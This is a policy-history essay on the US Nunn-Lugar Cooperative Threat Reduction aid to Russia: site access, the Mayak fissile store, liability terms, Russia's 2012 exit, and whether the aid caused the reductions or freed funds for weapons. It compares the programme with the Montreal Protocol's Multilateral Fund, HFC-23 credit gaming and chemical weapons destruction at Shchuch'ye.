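| Naval warhead sites | Navy | Energy | First upgrades at 33 of 36 sites |
| Central warhead storage | 12th Main Directorate | Defense | 42 of 123 km of fencing |
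| Civilian sites and naval fuel stores | Various | Energy | 85 of 110 buildings |
| Nuclear weapons complex | Atomic energy ministry | Energy | 14 of 133 buildings |

The Russian navy had itself asked for help, and it let Energy Department teams visit most of its sites, some of them four times. American officials suggested that the navy was more willing to admit civilian experts than Pentagon staff. The atomic energy ministry was much stricter. It held most of Russia's 600 tonnes of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium in 133 buildings, and the Americans had no access to 98 of them. Russian officials told GAO's auditors that they would probably never open the most sensitive areas.

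Signing an access agreement did not guarantee access. The Energy Department signed one with Russia's atomic energy ministry in September 2001, but it mostly specified who could visit, how often and for how long. In July 2002 the ministry used it to keep GAO's auditors out of two sites because their names were not on the approved list.

The Energy Department tried working without access at Snezhinsk, a closed weapons city, where it spent about $1 million on security for a building that no American had entered. It later used photographs and video to assess part of another building there, but by early 2003 it had not tried this anywhere else.

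Russia kept the Americans out of some depots for fear of espionage, but the United States also limited its own work. In January 2003 the US government told its departments to stop helping most sites where crews handled warheads for training or deployment, because better security there might also make Russia's nuclear force more effective. The Energy Department had already worked at 24 such naval sites and had to drop plans for further improvements.

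The Pentagon and the Russian defence ministry finally signed an access agreement in February 2003. By then the Pentagon had already placed an $83 million contract for full security systems at eight depots. This agreement worked better than the one with the atomic energy ministry, and by May 2013 the programme's scorecard listed upgrades at all 24 warhead storage sites it had planned to improve.

### The store at Mayak

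The fissile material store at Mayak, in the Urals, was meant to hold uranium and plutonium from dismantled warheads, so that a shortage of space would not slow the dismantling. American funding began in 1992 with up to $15 million for design help. The Pentagon offered up to $75 million towards construction in 1993 and took on more of the building work in 1995. In separate testimony to Congress, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, GAO said that Russia had not paid its agreed share of the cost. The store was finished in December 2003 at a cost of about $335 million. The Pentagon had spent a further $69.2 million on containers, but 6,240 of them ended up in storage in Barstow, California, because Congress had refused to fund the second wing they were meant for.

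The wing that was built could hold 25,344 containers, two-thirds for uranium and one-third for plutonium. In July 2003 the Russian atomic energy minister wrote that Russia would store 25 tonnes of plutonium there and no uranium. That would fill 6,250 containers, about a quarter of the space.

In February 1993, before construction of the store began, the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium once Russia had diluted it into reactor fuel, so one American programme was paying to store uranium that another was paying to remove. In 2000 the two countries also agreed that Russia would use up the plutonium in reactors, starting by the end of 2007. Pentagon officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that they did not know how the store's size had been chosen. Engineers later found that it could safely hold 100 tonnes of plutonium, so Russia at least had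 the option of using the empty space.

The more serious problem was that the Americans could not check what went in. At first they wanted to confirm that the material came from dismantled weapons, that it was secure and that Russia would never use it in weapons again. By August 1999 the two sides had agreed on procedures for checking security and future use. The Americans then stopped asking for proof of the material's origin and asked instead for proof that it was weapons-grade. The difficulty was probably technical as well as political, since measurements that identify plutonium from a warhead can also reveal something about its design.

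In 1997 a House committee warned that paying for the store before settling these questions would weaken the American position. Congress then blocked new construction money until the Secretary of Defense could report an agreement "incorporating the principle of transparency". He reported one in August 1999, based on a protocol that was supposedly almost finished. By July 2003 negotiators had held 17 rounds of talks without completing the protocol.

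By then the committee's warning had come true. In December 2002 American officials proposed an amendment that would commit Russia to storing at least 34 tonnes of plutonium. The Russians replied in January that the agreement didn't need amending because the store was already 90 percent complete. In June 2003 the Pentagon threatened to suspend its aid to the atomic energy ministry. The minister answered that the agreement's title, which referred to material from destroyed weapons, already made Russia's responsibilities clear. When GAO reviewed the programme in 2005, Russia had taken over the store and the United States still had no right to monitor it.

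### Who would pay for an accident

The umbrella agreement protected American contractors from almost all liability. Russia gave up its own claims for damage and took responsibility for claims by anyone else. The United States insisted on this because its contractors worked with explosives, toxic propellants and spent reactor fuel, and a single accident could have cost far more than a contract was worth. Russia also stayed outside the main international convention on nuclear liability until 2005, which makes the operator of a nuclear site pay for an accident, whoever supplied the equipment. Without the convention, victims might have sued an American supplier, and few companies would have taken that risk for a few million dollars.

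Russia objected that it would have to pay even if an American had caused the damage deliberately, and other donors accepted weaker protection. In May 2003 Russia signed a framework agreement with a group of mostly European governments for dealing with old submarines and nuclear waste. The agreement's liability protocol held individuals liable for harm they caused deliberately. The United States signed the framework but not the protocol, because it wanted to keep the fuller protection agreed in 1992. Also in 2003, two Energy Department agreements with Russia expired, largely because the two sides could not agree on liability. One covered research on disposing of plutonium, and the other helped create civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities.

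The umbrella agreement survived because so much money depended on it. Russia had given way in 1999 when the Pentagon prepared to stop work. In June 2006, just before the agreement expired, the two governments extended it for another seven years with the liability terms unchanged.

These terms made it harder to ask Russia for firmer promises. The Inspector General wanted Russia, the poorer partner, to accept a legal duty to use American-built plants, with consequences if it didn't. But the United States had not promised Russia any particular sum, and it accepted no liability for its contractors' mistakes.

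### Russia's exit

By 2012 Russia no longer needed the money enough to accept this. Its economy had grown from about $200 billion in 1999 to more than $2 trillion. In October 2012, eight months before the agreement was due to expire, the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia would not renew it in its existing form. The ministry pointed out that Russia had increased its own spending on disarmament, and it wanted a more equal arrangement.

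Russia's wealth only partly explains its refusal, because a rich country can still accept free help dismantling weapons. Russian officials disliked being treated as aid recipients, and the agreement gave Americans audit rights at Russian military sites but gave Russians none in return. The refusal also fitted a wider effort to end Russia's dependence on foreign aid, which dated from the 1990s. Three weeks before the announcement, Russia had ordered USAID, the American foreign aid agency, to leave the country.

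The two governments signed a much narrower replacement in June 2013, under the multilateral framework of 2003. The Pentagon stopped helping to destroy missiles, bombers and chemical weapons in Russia, and Russia continued the work at its own expense. Most of the remaining cooperation was Energy Department work on securing nuclear material.

That lasted about eighteen months. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, both governments cut back their contacts, and in December Russian officials told the Americans they would accept no more help at most remaining sites from the start of 2015. A few smaller projects continued, such as returning Russian-made reactor fuel from other countries.

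The security work was unfinished. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) found that the two countries had improved security at dozens of Russian sites over nearly two decades, but that little was known about the sites' condition since then, including whether Russia had maintained the American equipment. HSToday, a security news site, reported from the same study that the sites had become better at maintaining their own security systems by the time the Americans left. Demolishing a silo is permanent whoever governs Russia, but cameras and sensors need repairs and trained guards every year, and the United States could no longer pay for these or check on them.

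The programme had already begun to work outside the former Soviet Union. Congress allowed this in 2004, and the programme started by helping Albania destroy its chemical weapons. In their foreword to Harahan's history, Nunn and Lugar also mention Libya and Syria, and describe a growing effort to secure laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes a similar shift at the Energy Department, which aimed to share its methods of guarding nuclear material with other countries through training centres.

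Most of the money now goes to work on disease and biological weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 gave the programme $351 million, including $228 million for reducing biological threats. Strategic offensive arms elimination, which once paid for cutting up submarines and digging out silos, received $6.8 million. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so Russia no longer has any treaty-required reductions that another country could subsidise.

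## Did the money cause the reductions, or free Russian funds for new weapons?

After 2013 Russia kept scrapping missiles, now at its own expense. Critics of Nunn-Lugar had argued since 1991 that Russia would have paid for this itself without American aid, and that the aid mostly left Moscow with more money for new weapons. Nobody can observe what Russia would have done without the aid, so any answer is an estimate, and the evidence is better for some weapons than for others.

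### When a payment changes the outcome

Suppose a government is deciding whether to destroy a group of missiles. Destroying them costs the government C, which covers the demolition, any military value the missiles still have and the discomfort of letting foreigners watch. Their destruction is worth b to the government, which saves on guards and maintenance, removes a hazard and keeps a treaty alive. A foreign government that would feel safer without the missiles values their destruction at B and offers a subsidy S.

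Without the subsidy, the owner destroys the missiles if b is at least as large as C. With it, the owner needs b + S to cover C, so S has to be at least C − b. The payer won't go above B. The payment therefore changes the outcome only if C is greater than b, and both sides accept it only if

C − b ≤ S ≤ B

If b is already greater than C, the owner would have destroyed the missiles anyway and S is simply a transfer. With C = 10, B = 6 and an offer of S = 5, three different owners would behave like this:

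| Worth to the owner (b) | Without the subsidy | With a subsidy of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Destroys the missiles | Destroys them and pockets the 5 |
| 7 | Keeps them | Destroys them and comes out 2 ahead |
| 2 | Keeps them | Still keeps them, because it would need 8 |

The payer can't see how much the owner would do without the money, and the owner has a reason to understate it. In 1994 Russia's atomic energy ministry said that a shortage of storage space would eventually hold up the dismantling of warheads. GAO reported that October that American agencies could not confirm the shortage, and that some of them thought the Russian defence ministry had enough room. Supporters of the new storage facility at Mayak replied that if the United States refused to help, Russia could blame it for any delay.

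C also depends on how short of money the owner is. A government that can't pay its officers has to take money from other urgent needs to demolish missiles, so it may leave them standing even if it wants them gone.

Most of the work in Russia could be done in part, so the usual question was how much more of it was done because of the aid. For example, if a job costs $10 million and the recipient would have spent $4 million on it anyway, a payer that covers the full cost adds $6 million of work and frees $4 million of the recipient's money for other uses. The payer could have had the same result for $6 million by making the recipient keep spending its own $4 million. The 1991 law attempted something like this by requiring recipients to invest substantially in the work, but it set no figure.

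Not all of the freed money goes to weapons. If the recipient spends a quarter of any spare money on arms, the payment of 10 in this example adds 1 to its arms budget. The critics' objection is therefore strongest when the recipient would have done most of the work without the payment and spends most of its spare money on weapons.

### The critics' case

In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, told the sponsors that "money is fungible". He said the Soviet Union had already committed to destroying these weapons, and American intelligence showed that it was still modernising its strategic forces. Until it stopped, he argued, taxpayers who paid for the destruction would be subsidising the modernisation. He wondered why the Soviets should not be paying the United States. He suggested,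 as one alternative, that the United States take ownership of the nuclear material from the warheads and ship it out of the Soviet Union.

Wallop also distrusted the conditions in the bill. He thought a President could interpret words like "substantial" and "committed to" however he liked, and that governments tend to overlook treaty violations when they want to do other business. Nunn tightened the modernisation clause at Wallop's prompting, but Wallop still voted no, along with seven other Republicans. The Clinton administration's yearly certifications of Russia later supported his view fairly well.

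In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a briefing that called the programme a wasteful illusion and urged Congress to end the funding. Cato argued that the emergency of 1991 had passed and that the programme had become a Pentagon bureaucracy without achieving its main purpose of destroying nuclear weapons. It said that projects such as officers' housing and factory conversion did little or nothing to stop proliferation. Its most serious charge was that the aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed resources for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons.

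These two complaints don't fit together well, because a programme that has spent little can't have freed much Russian money. Russian troops entered Chechnya in December 1994. By June of that year, the Pentagon had paid out about $50 million across all four countries. By the following May, according to GAO, it had paid out almost $20 million for dismantling delivery systems in Russia, though contractors had already done work worth $56 million. Even if Russia would otherwise have paid for all that work, the saving was small for a country at war. The Cato briefing partly conceded this by suggesting that the lack of accomplishment might be a blessing. Its charge that the programme freed money for weapons makes more sense as a warning about a larger programme later.

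Woolf reports similar objections in the House, where some members believed the programme was weakening American security by subsidising the Russian defence establishment, and others thought the Clinton administration was exaggerating the programme's results. In the debate on the fiscal 1997 budget, some members proposed making the aid depend on a range of Russian military and foreign policies, but Congress left these conditions out of the final law.

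The objection came back under George W. Bush. In *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general, recalls Republicans arguing in those years that Russia was investing heavily in its nuclear arsenal and could scrap its old weapons without help.

Russia did modernise, and it built the SS-27 during the aid years. But this doesn't show that the aid paid for the missile, and the aid was probably too small to have paid for much of it. American funding for eliminating strategic arms in Russia averaged about $91 million a year. With the illustrative fractions from the example above, the aid would have added about $9 million a year to Russian spending on weapons. It would have added the full $91 million if Russia would otherwise have done all the work itself at the same price, and had put everything it saved into missiles.

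### The defenders' replies

Lugar agreed with Wallop that the Soviet Union or its successors might eventually destroy the weapons without American money, but he thought it was worth paying to have them destroyed sooner. He added that the President could hire American contractors for the work, and that Americans on the ground could verify it better than ever before. Nunn expected a very large cut in Soviet arms production by the spring of 1992, because the republics were no longer sending Moscow the money. He also pointed out that food aid, which the United States was already sending, was just as fungible.

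Biden would have dropped the conditions altogether. He compared the Soviet Union to a man who is pointing a gun at your head and doesn't know how to unload it. He argued that you would show the man how, even if he had broken his promise to get rid of the dynamite in his garage.

The comparison works only if Moscow really couldn't dismantle its weapons without help. Biden told the Senate that, according to a high-ranking aide to Gorbachev, the Soviet military would need 40 years to dismantle its nuclear arsenal, or 750 warheads a year for an arsenal of 30,000. Yet by 1994 Russian officials were reporting a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a year, and they had told the Americans that they didn't want help with dismantling warheads. Both figures came from Moscow, which was asking for assistance when it gave the slower one. Still, the refusal suggests that Russia's own benefit from dismantling warheads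 exceeded the cost, so a subsidy would have given it money without causing more warheads to be dismantled.

Defenders also pointed out that the aid came as equipment and services. Such aid could still free Russian funds, but only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the work itself. Their more important claim is therefore that demolition was a low priority for Russia, which was truer of some weapons than of others. American officials acknowledged that Russia already had tools for dismantling launchers similar to the cranes, bulldozers and cutters they planned to send.

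Chemical weapons were different because Russia was spending so little to destroy them that little of the American aid could have freed Russian funds for other uses. American officials concluded in 1994 that Russia would probably give a low priority to paying for the work. Russian estimates put the cost of destroying the stockpile at $5 billion to $10 billion, but the 1995 federal budget set aside only about $21 million. At that rate, the work would have taken about 240 years even at the lower estimate. If Russia had responded to American aid by cancelling its own contribution, it would have freed only $21 million a year, however much the United States spent. However, the aid also took many years to destroy any weapons.

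Much of the money never reached Russia. Of the $612 million that the programme had spent on the country by 1996, only $233 million went to Russian contractors and institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (1999). (The larger figure probably includes money that the Pentagon had committed but not yet paid out.) The Carnegie Endowment considered this a waste, but it should have reassured the senators who worried that the aid would free Russian funds for weapons. Russia would never have paid an American firm's overheads, so it saved nothing when the Pentagon paid them. How much money a subsidy frees depends on what the recipient would otherwise have spent, which can be much less than what the donor pays.

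Lugar's point about access was partly right. Americans inspected work at shipyards and missile plants that few foreigners had ever seen, though Russia kept them away from its most sensitive nuclear sites. Dvorkin recalls that some high-ranking Russians called the Americans' access to state secrets unacceptable and even humiliating. Access was therefore one of the drawbacks for Russia included in C, and the United States had to offer enough to compensate for it.

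The defenders' most common argument was that the programme was cheap. Its first seven years cost less than $3 billion, which *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*, from the Arms Control Association, points out was less than the United States was spending on missile defence research every year. William Perry, as Secretary of Defense, called the programme "defense by other means". These comparisons show that the payment (S) was well below the benefit to the United States (B). The critics were mainly claiming that Russia's own benefit from the reductions (b) was above its cost of making them (C). Both claims can be true, because a payment can be tiny compared with the benefit and still buy something that was going to happen anyway.

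### Reductions that came before the aid

The best evidence for the critics is the timing. In 1995 the Pentagon told GAO that the programme had contributed to eliminating about 630 strategic launchers and bombers since the Soviet collapse. But Russia had eliminated more than 400 of them by July 1994, and the first American equipment for this work did not arrive until that September. At least 63 percent of the total were therefore eliminated without the equipment. Some of the 400 may predate the law, because GAO had earlier said they were eliminated over the previous four years.

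Programme officials had also claimed that Russia could not meet its START I obligations without American aid. In 1994 GAO called this overstated, noting that Russia had been dismantling delivery systems under arms control treaties for decades without it. The officials conceded the point, but then said that Russia would need the aid for START II and that the aid would speed up the work. The Russians agreed in general terms that the aid could make their efforts more flexible and efficient, but they never said how much faster they would go.

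By April 1995, four months after START I entered into force, Russia had eliminated enough launchers to meet the treaty's final limit on delivery systems, but it had not yet met the limit on warheads. Both countries declared in December 2001, the treaty's deadline, that they had reached all the final limits. Russia's meeting the deadline is weak evidence that the aid caused the reductions, because Russia had met one of the two main limits more than six years early, when it had received only about 40 percent of the equipment the Americans had promised.

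The Pentagon also predicted that the aid would let Russia meet both START I and START II by 2001, two years ahead of schedule. START II never took effect, so nobody can check that prediction.

Warheads also moved before much of the American aid arrived. Russia had finished withdrawing tactical warheads from the other republics before the Americans began delivering the armoured blankets meant to protect warheads in transit. Kazakhstan's last warhead had left by April 1995, when the country had received less than $50,000 in dismantlement aid. Belarus had received none by then, though more than half of its missiles had gone.

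This evidence strongly suggests that American equipment did not cause the early reductions. It is much weaker evidence against American promises having caused them, because a government can act in the hope of money that arrives later. The State Department and the Pentagon both made this argument to GAO, which did not dispute that the programme had a political effect. Ukraine, for example, entered the agreement partly in return for aid. Promises are a less convincing explanation for Russia's reductions, because Russia was already deactivating missiles when Congress passed the law and wanted to remain a nuclear power in any case.

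The early reductions were also the easy ones. Most of the missiles Russia scrapped first were old, and it still had little experience with large solid-fuel motors. Russian officials told GAO in 1995 that moving and disposing of rocket fuel was their worst bottleneck. This bottleneck had forced them to stop dismantling SS-18s in Kazakhstan for three months. The officials said they would need help even if START II never came into force.

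### When Russia could no longer pay

The case for the aid is much stronger after about 1996. With American equipment alone, the Russian shipyards had not finished dismantling a single missile submarine in three years, but they sped up sharply once the Pentagon began paying for the labour in 1998. Since the yards and the kind of work stayed the same and the main change was the pay, this is probably the programme's clearest evidence that American money caused reductions that would not otherwise have happened.

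Harahan describes a rise in Russian requests for help after the rouble collapsed in 1998. This fits the idea that Russia wanted the work done and could not afford it, but a poor government will ask for help with jobs whether or not it had planned to pay for them itself. The slow work at the shipyards before 1998 is better evidence that Russia lacked the money, because nobody in Moscow gained anything from leaving reactors to rust in harbour.

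Dvorkin says the programme destroyed only missiles near the end of their extended service lives, in reply to Russians who thought the Americans had used it to disarm their country. If he is right, Russia lost little by giving up the missiles, and the United States paid mainly to dispose of weapons that Russia would soon have retired anyway. Disposal still mattered, because it affected the treaty count and because an abandoned submarine could leak. Dvorkin also says the aid was crucial when the former Soviet states were severely short of money.

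He also describes how Russian officials once tried to put a single organisation in charge of each project, as Ukraine had done. The plan needed the approval of every ministry involved, and it failed because none of them wanted to lose a source of financing. The ministries evidently valued some of the subsidy regardless of whether it helped dismantle missiles.

Nikolai Shumkov, Russia's manager of the eliminations, estimated that Russia's share of the costs rose from about a fifth in the 1990s to a little over half under Putin. The increase may show commitment, and the 1991 law asked for it, but it also gave Russia more spending that aid could replace. A recipient can cut its own spending by a dollar for every dollar of aid only while it is still paying part of the bill. In 1997 Shumkov's budget had no money for treaty obligations, so aid in that period could hardly have freed any. Aid could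 have freed more in the 2000s, when Russia was paying about half. Russia doesn't seem to have cut its own spending in response, since its share was rising, but its income was rising too, and it might have paid still more without the aid.

Russia's actions after 2013 support the view that the later aid was less necessary. Russia met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline, although it had been close to most of them from the beginning. In September 2017 it finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, a job it had barely funded in 1995. But Russia was many times richer by then, so this shows very little about what it could have afforded in the 1990s. Russia also still had some American help. Dvorkin noted in 2015 that American-funded equipment for cutting up missiles at Surovatikha was apparently still in operation.

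The money probably had little effect on whether Russia met START I's limit on delivery systems. It greatly sped up the dismantling of submarines after 1998, and probably did the same for the disposal of solid-fuel missiles. By the late 2000s, a growing share of it likely went to work that Russia could have paid for itself. Russia could never divert much to new weapons, mainly because it had been spending so little of its own money on demolition in the years when it depended most on the aid.

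### Why the scorecard could not settle it

The programme's official scorecard was a count of outputs, such as demolished silos, including any that the owner would have demolished anyway. Measuring the aid's effect would have required comparing that count with an estimate of what would have happened without the aid.

The scorecard doesn't show what Russia would have destroyed without the money, though people often read it as if it did. Dvorkin, for instance, gives the programme's total funding of $8.79 billion, lists the missiles, silos and submarines destroyed, and says the funds allowed for their destruction. But the total also includes money for work on chemical and biological weapons, and the list includes missiles that Russia scrapped mostly by itself.

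GAO objected to this kind of accounting early on. In 1995 the Pentagon credited a combination of leverage and direct aid with several achievements, including the deactivation of missiles carrying 2,825 warheads since the Soviet collapse. GAO wrote that the Pentagon's comments implied the programme deserved credit for every missile and warhead deactivated since December 1991, although the aid had only begun to arrive in mid-1993. The Pentagon also said that Russia was "today" using American guillotine shears to cut up bombers, but Russia had used only lighter American tools to strip the aircraft, and nobody expected the shears to be in use before July.

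The auditors preferred to measure "specific material impact", meaning the actual use of the aid to achieve the programme's aims, and found it limited so far. They asked the Pentagon several times to show how many weapons each country had eliminated with American equipment, but it never did. Pentagon officials eventually said this might be impossible to work out.

GAO's measure can overstate or understate the programme's effect. It gives the programme full credit for a bomber that Russian workers cut up with American shears, even if they could have used their own tools. It also leaves out any promise of aid that persuaded a parliament to ratify a treaty. The Pentagon and the State Department objected to that omission, with some justification.

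The programme also lacked a target for measuring progress. In 1994 GAO found that officials had not estimated what it would take to achieve their main aims. They planned to request $400 million every year because they believed Congress found this amount acceptable.

The Energy Department had a similar problem with its work on Russian nuclear sites. In 2007, GAO recommended that the department revise the measures it used to track its progress in securing buildings, according to a list of official reviews published by the National Academies.

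A scorecard of destroyed weapons can understate a programme's value as well as overstate it. Nunn and Lugar write in their foreword to Harahan's history that nobody can determine what tragedies the programme may have prevented. If better guards or a paid job stopped a single theft of plutonium, that could have been worth more than destroying all the silos, but the scorecard would not include it.

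The Pentagon could have learned more about the effect of its demolition aid by asking Russia for its retirement schedule and demolition budget before offering the money, then comparing them with what happened. Russia might have refused or given misleading figures. But the programme also had something close to a control group in the retired Russian submarines that did not qualify for American money because they had never carried ballistic missiles. They belonged to the same navy as the missile submarines, and many lay in the same harbours. The difference in how long the two groups waited to be dismantled would be a fair estimate of how much time the aid saved.

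## Other treaties in which richer parties paid for poorer parties' compliance

The Pentagon never worked out what Russia would have spent on demolition by itself, so it had no baseline for calculating a subsidy. Payments under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, do use such a baseline. Through the Multilateral Fund, rich countries pay developing ones the incremental cost of giving up the chemicals. Donors have tried other pricing rules elsewhere, including one that rewarded factories for making more of a gas they were paid to destroy.

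### The Multilateral Fund

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the richer parties agreed in London in 1990 to finance poorer countries' switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. The Multilateral Fund began work the next year and now supports nearly 150 countries. An executive committee of seven donor and seven recipient governments decides what it will pay for. The donors divide the bill according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. The United States has the largest share, about 22 percent. A donor can make up to a fifth of its contribution by carrying out projects itself.

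The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* sets out what the Fund covers. A factory that stops using a banned chemical can claim for new equipment, patents, retraining and the higher price of substitutes. A chemical plant that closes early can claim for the capacity it loses. The committee starts from the cheapest workable option, deducts any savings and checks that no item appears twice. It pays higher running costs only for a transition period. Roughly, then:

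incremental cost = conversion cost + extra running costs for a limited time − savings

The committee also sets a ceiling per kilogram. The current ceilings apply to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed to cut them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), the ceiling is $13.76 per kilogram for makers of household refrigerators, $16.50 for commercial refrigeration and $9.00 for insulating foam. Small firms can get about a third more.

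Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 100 tonnes of HFCs a year. Its funding is capped at $1,376,000, of which no more than $575,000 can normally go to running costs. If new equipment costs $900,000, new components add $300,000 to running costs during the transition and a cheaper refrigerant saves $100,000, the factory receives $1.1 million. If it chooses a production line that brings the total to $2 million, it receives only $1,376,000 and has to find the rest elsewhere.

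A producer of the chemicals gets different funding, because closing a chemical plant costs more than converting a refrigerator line. It can claim lost profits, compensation for its workers and the cost of dismantling the plant. CTR never paid for lost profits, and Congress barred it from paying to retrain workers.

The Fund's main protection against gaming is a cut-off date. For most developing countries, factories that began using HFCs after 1 January 2020 get no funding, so nobody can profit by building a plant just to be paid to convert it. Firms that had already used their own money to switch from older chemicals to HFCs remain eligible, so they aren't penalized for acting early.

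The cut-off date doesn't stop a country from using more of the chemicals in the baseline years that determine its grant. Countries that use small amounts receive a flat sum based on their repair trade's average consumption in those years. A country averaging just under 200 tonnes gets $190,000, and one averaging just over gets $325,000. The committee set these bands in 2023, after the baseline years of some countries (2020 to 2022) had already passed. Countries with baseline years of 2024 to 2026 knew the bands in advance.

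By May 2025 the Fund had approved $4.28 billion since 1991, and its projects had eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each does. That was 2 percent more than planned, and the cost was about $8,600 a tonne. But UNEP adds production and consumption together, so it can count the same kilogram twice, once when one funded plant stops making it and again when another stops using it. The cost was about $14,600 a tonne if only consumption is counted.

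MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), an assessment by a network of donor governments, called the Fund extremely successful at helping countries comply. It particularly praised the independent verification that comes with each instalment of a national phase-out plan. But it also found that the Fund's own evaluations tended to present findings without explaining them, and that project proposals did not examine what might later undo the results.

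The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had paid China to shut down its CFC production, but verifying that registered plants had closed could not reveal new, illegal ones. In 2018, atmospheric scientists found from air samples that emissions of CFC-11, a banned foam-blowing chemical, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The Fund calculates each project's cost carefully, but the parties set its total budget by bargaining. It had $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for the following three years, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. At Kigali in November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, 57 percent of the panel's lowest estimate. Only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is carried over from earlier years, according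 to the Ozone Secretariat. The Protocol recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this financing, so donors who cut the budget also give recipients an excuse for missing their targets.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The committee was much slower to agree on the HFC price guidelines. It began discussing them in 2017 and agreed on most of them in December 2024.

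### Paying the market price for HFC-23

The best-known case of recipients gaming an environmental payment arose under a different treaty, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and involved HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet part of their emission targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and the market set its price, regardless of what the reduction had cost.

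HFC-23 traps so much heat that the Clean Development Mechanism counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 as waste with every tonne of refrigerant earned 351 credits by burning it. At €10 each, the credits were worth about €3,500, more than the tonne of refrigerant. Michael Wara, then a researcher at Stanford, estimated in 2007 that buyers would pay €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits by 2012, and that destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

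In the terms of the earlier example, the subsidy S was nearly fifty times the cost C. Overpaying wastes money but doesn't by itself cause more pollution. Here, however, the recipients could also increase the quantity they were paid for, either by making more refrigerant or by running the process so that it produced more waste.

The mechanism's regulators had foreseen this, so they admitted only plants that had already operated for several years, limited the output that could earn credits to past levels and capped the waste rate at 3 percent. But plants could still earn more credits by raising their waste rate to the cap. In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch published monitoring data from plants that had produced more HFC-23 when they could earn credits for it and less when they could not. The regulators cut the permitted waste rate to 1 percent in 2011, and the European Union, the largest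 buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

The scheme prevented emissions, because some of the waste gas, HFC-23, would have been released without the payments. The payments also gave governments a financial reason to protect the scheme. China, for example, taxed HFC-23 credits at 65 percent.

The Multilateral Fund now covers HFC-23 too, but it pays the cost of reducing or destroying the gas instead of buying credits, which removes the profit from producing more. Checking emissions remains a problem. The Kigali meeting in 2026 was still discussing a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the larger amount that scientists infer from the atmosphere.

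CTR was never open to this kind of gaming. A missile costs far more to build than anyone would pay to dismantle it, and START I's data exchange had listed the weapons before Congress offered any money.

### Chemical weapons at Shchuch'ye

Russia declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and promised under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning them, to destroy them all by 2007. It later asked for an extension to 2012 and said it could not afford the work. The United States funded a plant at Shchuch'ye to destroy about 5,450 tonnes of nerve agent, roughly a seventh of the total. A European group led by Germany built a plant at Gorny to destroy blister agent.

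No rule set how much the United States would pay for the plant at Shchuch'ye. The Pentagon estimated the cost, and Congress decided each year how much to provide. Members of the House objected that old shells in Siberia were more of an environmental problem for Russia than a threat to the United States. They tried to cut $53.4 million from the fiscal 1999 budget. A year later they ended construction funding and had the programme improve security at Russia's chemical weapons depots instead. This cost less and protected Americans against theft of the weapons, but it did not destroy them.

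Funding resumed in fiscal 2002. The Congressional Research Service gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 50 | 50 |
| 2003 | 133.6 | 50 |
| 2004 | 200 | 200 |
| 2005 | 158.4 | 158.4 |
| 2006 | 108.5 | 108.5 |
| 2007 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 2008 | 0 | 6 |
| 2009 | 0 | 1 |

By fiscal 2008 the two sides had reversed positions. The administration requested no money, and the House committee tried to add nearly $43 million because it doubted the Pentagon could finish the plant while Russian construction costs were rising.

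Congress also set conditions for Shchuch'ye. The President had to certify that Russia would contribute at least $25 million a year, destroy all its nerve agent and be open about the size of its stockpile, and that other countries would help pay. Russia did not meet all of these conditions, so Congress let the President waive them, at first for one year and then repeatedly until 2011.

In 2003 the House proposed a matching rule for fiscal 2004, under which the United States could contribute no more than twice what Russia and other countries put in, beyond an initial $71 million. By that December six other countries had given $69 million. Not counting Russian money, this would have released $138 million of the $200 million the administration wanted. The Senate's negotiators got the rule removed. Matching can draw in donors who would otherwise let the United States pay, but if they don't respond,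 the United States has to delay a project it wants finished.

Some of the smaller donors saved on administration by giving their money to Britain, which managed projects at Shchuch'ye for them. They mostly paid for infrastructure around the plant, such as its power supply and a railway from the depot. Each country could finance something it could inspect and finish, but the plant depended on all of them completing their parts.

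The plant began work in March 2009 and had destroyed 2,365 tonnes by September 2011. At that pace, the whole task would take nearly six years, rather than the three and a half the planners had expected. Russia paid for most of its chemical weapons destruction itself and finished ten years after the original deadline.

### Albania, Libya and Syria

Albania had a much smaller stockpile, about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, that its former communist government had left in a bunker. The United States paid roughly $40 million to destroy it, or about $2.5 million a tonne, and the work ended in 2007. The American share at Shchuch'ye was expected to be about $163,000 a tonne. Even a tiny stockpile needs an incinerator, trained crews and guards, so a price per tonne taken from a large project would have been useless for estimating the cost in Albania.

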